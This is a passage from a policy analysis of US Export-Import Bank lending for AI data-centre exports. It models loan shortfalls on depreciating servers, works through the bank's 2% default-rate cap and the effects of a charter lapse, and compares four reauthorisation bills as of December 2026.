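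Suppose the Indonesian company's $200 million order consists of $100 million of AI servers, $60 million of cooling and electrical equipment, and $40 million of software and installation, which have no resale value. Assume the servers lose 40% of their remaining value each year and the other equipment loses 15%. These rates are illustrative, not market data. The table compares the equipment's resale value with what the company would still owe on its $170 million loan, which it repays in equal yearly instalments of principal.

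| End of year | Resale value | Owed on a ten-year loan | Shortfall | Owed on a five-year loan | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $111 million | $153 million | $42 million | $136 million | $25 million |
| 2 | $79 million | $136 million | $57 million | $102 million | $23 million |
| 3 | $58 million | $119 million | $61 million | $68 million | $10 million |
| 4 | $44 million | $102 million | $58 million | $34 million | None |
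| 5 | $34 million | $85 million | $51 million | Nothing | None |

If the company defaulted after three years, the bank would lose about $61 million on the ten-year loan, more than four times its $13.6 million fee. Still, ignoring interest and legal costs, the fees on many such loans would cover the losses if no more than about 22% of borrowers defaulted at that point. If the equipment turned out to be worthless, the limit would be about 11%.

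Chips might hold their value better than this, especially while they are scarce. If the servers lost only 20% of their value a year, the shortfall after three years would be about $31 million. But the bank might get less than the normal resale price, because it would have to remove the servers from a building in Jakarta and export controls could limit who could buy them. Data centres are also most likely to fail when demand for AI computing is weak, and other owners would then be selling their servers too.

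A shorter loan reduces the possible loss but makes default more likely. To make its payments on the ten-year loan, the data centre in the earlier example has to sell about 70% of its capacity in the first year. A five-year loan would raise that to 99%.

The bank could split the loan, giving the company five years to pay for the servers and ten for everything else. If each half were $85 million, the data centre would need to sell about 85% of its capacity in the first year, and the shortfall after three years would fall from $61 million to $35 million. Splitting the loan seems a sensible compromise for a buyer with signed customers. The bank could also ask for a larger down payment, but that would defeat much of the purpose of ExportAI, which seems designed to let buyers put less money down.

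Resale value matters less if the borrower has other income. A telecoms company can repay the loan from its phone business, and a government can use taxes. The bank takes the most risk when it lends to a company whose only asset is one data centre.

Better checks on borrowers could also prevent some losses. The Government Accountability Office (2026), in *Export-Import Bank*, found that the bank could reduce its credit risk by using data on overdue debts to the federal government more widely. This would probably help more with American exporters than with foreign data-centre owners, because few of those owners are likely to have owed the government money before.

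### The 2% default-rate cap

The bank's charter defines the default rate as the required payments that are overdue, divided by the total amount of the financing involved. The bank must calculate it at least quarterly. Once the rate reaches 2%, the law freezes the bank's loans, guarantees and insurance at the amount outstanding on the last day of that quarter.

The Congressional Research Service describes the freeze as a ban on new financing, but read literally, it would let the bank make new loans as borrowers repaid old ones. Even then, the seller in a large AI deal might have to wait for other borrowers, such as airlines, to repay their loans.

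The bank has $34.8 billion of exposure, so its default rate of 1.023% means about $356 million of payments are overdue. The freeze would start at a rate of 2%, or $696 million, which is another $340 million in overdue payments.

That is only a rough estimate, because exposure may not be the right figure to divide by. Exposure includes money that the bank has promised but not yet paid out. On the other hand, "financing involved" could include parts of loans that borrowers have already repaid. If the right total were $27 billion, another $260 million of overdue payments would be enough. If it were $50 billion, the bank could absorb about $490 million. (Both totals are assumptions.)

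How many borrowers that represents depends on what counts as overdue. The Indonesian company has to pay $27.2 million in principal and interest in the first year. If only missed instalments counted, 13 such companies would have to miss a year's payments to add $340 million. But a default can make the entire loan due at once. If the whole $170 million counted, two defaults would bring the bank roughly to the cap.

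#### One large borrower or ten small ones

The cap makes large loans particularly dangerous for the bank. Suppose it lends $1 billion to one data-centre developer that has a 5% chance of defaulting. If a default makes the whole balance count as overdue, this borrower alone has a 5% chance of triggering the freeze.

Now suppose the bank makes ten loans of $100 million to companies that each have the same 5% chance of defaulting. The expected loss is the same, but four of the ten would have to default to trigger the freeze. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1%. It would be much higher if all ten companies depended on the same cloud customer or on global demand for AI computing.

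Growth in safe lending lowers the bank's default rate and leaves more room under the cap. If the bank paid out the full $10 billion for Project Vault and its overdue payments stayed the same, the default rate would fall to about 0.8%, and the bank could absorb another $540 million in overdue payments before reaching the cap. This is also a weakness of the measure, since a bank that expands quickly can look safer for a few years simply because its new borrowers have not had time to default.

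The bank is the only export credit agency with such a cap and freeze, according to its own inspector general. Third Way's *Strengthening EXIM Strengthening America* argues that Congress should loosen the cap so that the bank can take more risk in emerging industries. When introducing a bill in March, senators who want to exempt nuclear projects argued more narrowly that one failed project should not stop the bank from approving anything else (Office of Senator McCormick, 2026).

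A failed data centre in Jakarta could hold up an unrelated loan for an Iowa tractor exporter. Exempting the riskiest loans would prevent this, but Congress could then learn little about them from the default rate. It would make more sense to give AI and other high-risk lending a separate default limit, so that heavy losses there would stop only that kind of lending.

### If the charter expires

Without a renewal, the bank generally could not approve new loans, guarantees or insurance after 31 December. It could still collect payments, honour its guarantees and manage its existing loans, which the law calls "an orderly liquidation". The guarantee for the data centre in Côte d'Ivoire would therefore remain in force.

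During a lapse, ExportAI could not finance anything new. EXIM has not announced any deals under the initiative, so a lapse could stop it before its first one. The Indonesian company would keep its guarantee if the board had already approved it. If staff were still reviewing its credit, the company would have to wait, borrow at home or give up the purchase.

The rest of the government's AI export effort would continue. The Commerce Department could still designate packages, promote them abroad and prioritise their licence applications. DFC could still invest in data centres, because Congress renewed it separately in December 2025.

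The China and Transformational Exports Program has its own expiry date, also 31 December. A bill that renewed the bank but not the program would leave the status of AI lending unclear. The board could perhaps keep its easier content rules as ordinary bank policy, but AI exports would lose their special legal status. The exposure cap is less urgent because the current limit applies through fiscal 2027.

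A short lapse in the bank's charter need not do much harm. Congress has sometimes renewed the charter after it expired and backdated the renewal. In 1974 it passed three extensions of two to seven weeks each, two of them after the previous deadline had passed. A data-centre purchase that takes a year to arrange could survive a short lapse.

A long lapse would be worse. The bank's inspector general found that the lapses of 2015 to 2019 damaged its reputation with customers and its ability to find new business. The default rate could also rise while the bank was closed, because good borrowers would repay their loans and overdue debts would remain. If exposure fell to about $18 billion and overdue payments stayed at $356 million, the rate would reach 2%, and the bank's lending could be frozen when it reopened.

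### Four proposals in Congress

Only two of the four main proposals would keep the bank open past 31 December.

S. 3772, the U.S. Senate's *Export-Import Bank Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), is the simplest proposal. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would extend the bank's existing powers for ten years, its longest renewal ever, and change little else. A draft that House Financial Services Committee members discussed in March would renew the bank for five years.

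The other two bills would change what the bank does and how much risk it can take, but would not extend its charter. S. 4781, which Senator Chuck Schumer and 12 other Democrats introduced in June, would expand the bank's role in financing American factories (full text in the Congressional Record, 2026). Warner and the Republican Jim Risch introduced S. 5254, the *Civil Nuclear Export Act of 2026* (2026), to help American nuclear companies compete with Russian and Chinese ones, and did not mention AI when they introduced it (Office of Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, Warner Introduce Civil Nuclear Export Act to Strengthen U.S. Competitiveness*, 2026).

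| | S. 3772 | House draft | S. 4781 | S. 5254 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Extended to 2036 | Extended to 2031 | No extension | No extension |
| Exposure cap | $135 billion through fiscal 2037 | $135 billion through fiscal 2031 | $205 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2033 | No change reported |
| Default rules | No change | No change reported | Separate limits of 2%, 4% and 10% for different kinds of lending | Limit rises to 4%, with some lending excluded |
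| China and Transformational Exports Program | Extended to 2036 | Extended to 2031, with nuclear energy added | Nuclear energy added, no extension | Nuclear energy added, no extension |

#### How much risk the new default rules would allow

S. 4781 would divide the bank's lending into three portfolios. The limit would be 10% for both the China and Transformational Exports Program, which covers AI, and the new programme for American factories. For ordinary export credit, it would be 2% for oil and gas and 4% for everything else.

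Separate limits are a good idea, but the bill would calculate them in a way that makes them almost meaningless. It would count only overdue payments that the bank expects to turn into net losses, and divide them by the $205 billion exposure cap instead of the size of the portfolio. The China and Transformational Exports Program could have almost $20.5 billion of expected losses before reaching its 10% limit. The program had approved only about $8 billion by the end of fiscal 2025, so it could lose all of that and still be far below the limit.

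If Congress divided the losses by the program's own lending, a 10% limit on an $8 billion portfolio would take effect at $800 million in losses. That would still allow much more risk than today's rules, but losses could eventually stop the lending. The bill also lets the board exclude loans that push the rate over the limit, and lets the Commerce Secretary lift a freeze in the national interest. The secretary also designates the AI packages, so the same official could choose which exports get easier terms and let lending resume after losses on them triggered a freeze.

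S. 5254 would raise the general limit to 4% and exclude up to $50 billion of lending under the China and Transformational Exports Program from the default-rate calculation, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is more than the bank's entire current exposure. A failed AI loan would therefore probably not count towards the default rate, although taxpayers would still bear the loss. S. 4228, the U.S. Senate's *American Competitiveness for Exports in Nuclear Energy Act of 2026* (2026), would also exclude the program's loans, as well as nuclear loans.

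ExportAI can begin without any of these changes. The bank has plenty of room under its exposure cap, and the first few AI loans are unlikely to cause enough defaults to trigger a freeze. Congress could renew the charter now and see how the first borrowers perform before letting the bank take more risk.

#### Five years or ten

A ten-year renewal would reassure exporters and foreign buyers that the bank will still be able to finance their next purchase. This matters for AI because a data centre operator that buys chips in 2027 may want to replace them by 2031. Existing loans would survive a lapse in the bank's charter, so the charter doesn't need to last as long as the loans.

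A five-year renewal would make Congress revisit the decision at about the time the first ExportAI loans have a meaningful repayment record. A ten-year renewal with a required public review of AI lending halfway through could provide much the same benefit, but Congress could ignore a review more easily than an expiry date.

Members may also want protection against conflicts of interest before they agree to either. S. 4781 would bar the bank from supporting companies in which the president, members of Congress, senior officials or their close relatives hold a significant stake.

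### The position in early December 2026

Fitzgerald reported that Congress had still not renewed the bank at the start of December. *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa* (Stanley, 2026), dated 30 November, makes recommendations for the renewal. The Senate Banking Committee's *Hearings* page lists one hearing on the subject in 2026, on 26 March. On 3 December the committee had a hearing scheduled on export controls for AI, but none on the bank.

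According to Cai, the most likely route to renewal earlier in the year was the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress used to renew DFC in 2025. Jovanovic has urged Congress to pass at least a narrow renewal first and discuss broader reforms later, while the White House seemed to want something more ambitious.

Congress could also extend the bank's authority through a government funding bill, as it has before. The current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026), so Congress has to pass a funding measure or let parts of the government shut down.

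The board could lose its quorum soon afterwards. Bachus's term ends on 20 January 2027, though he can stay for up to six months if no successor is in place. If he leaves before the Senate confirms another director, the board would have only two members, too few to approve a large AI loan even if the bank has a new charter.
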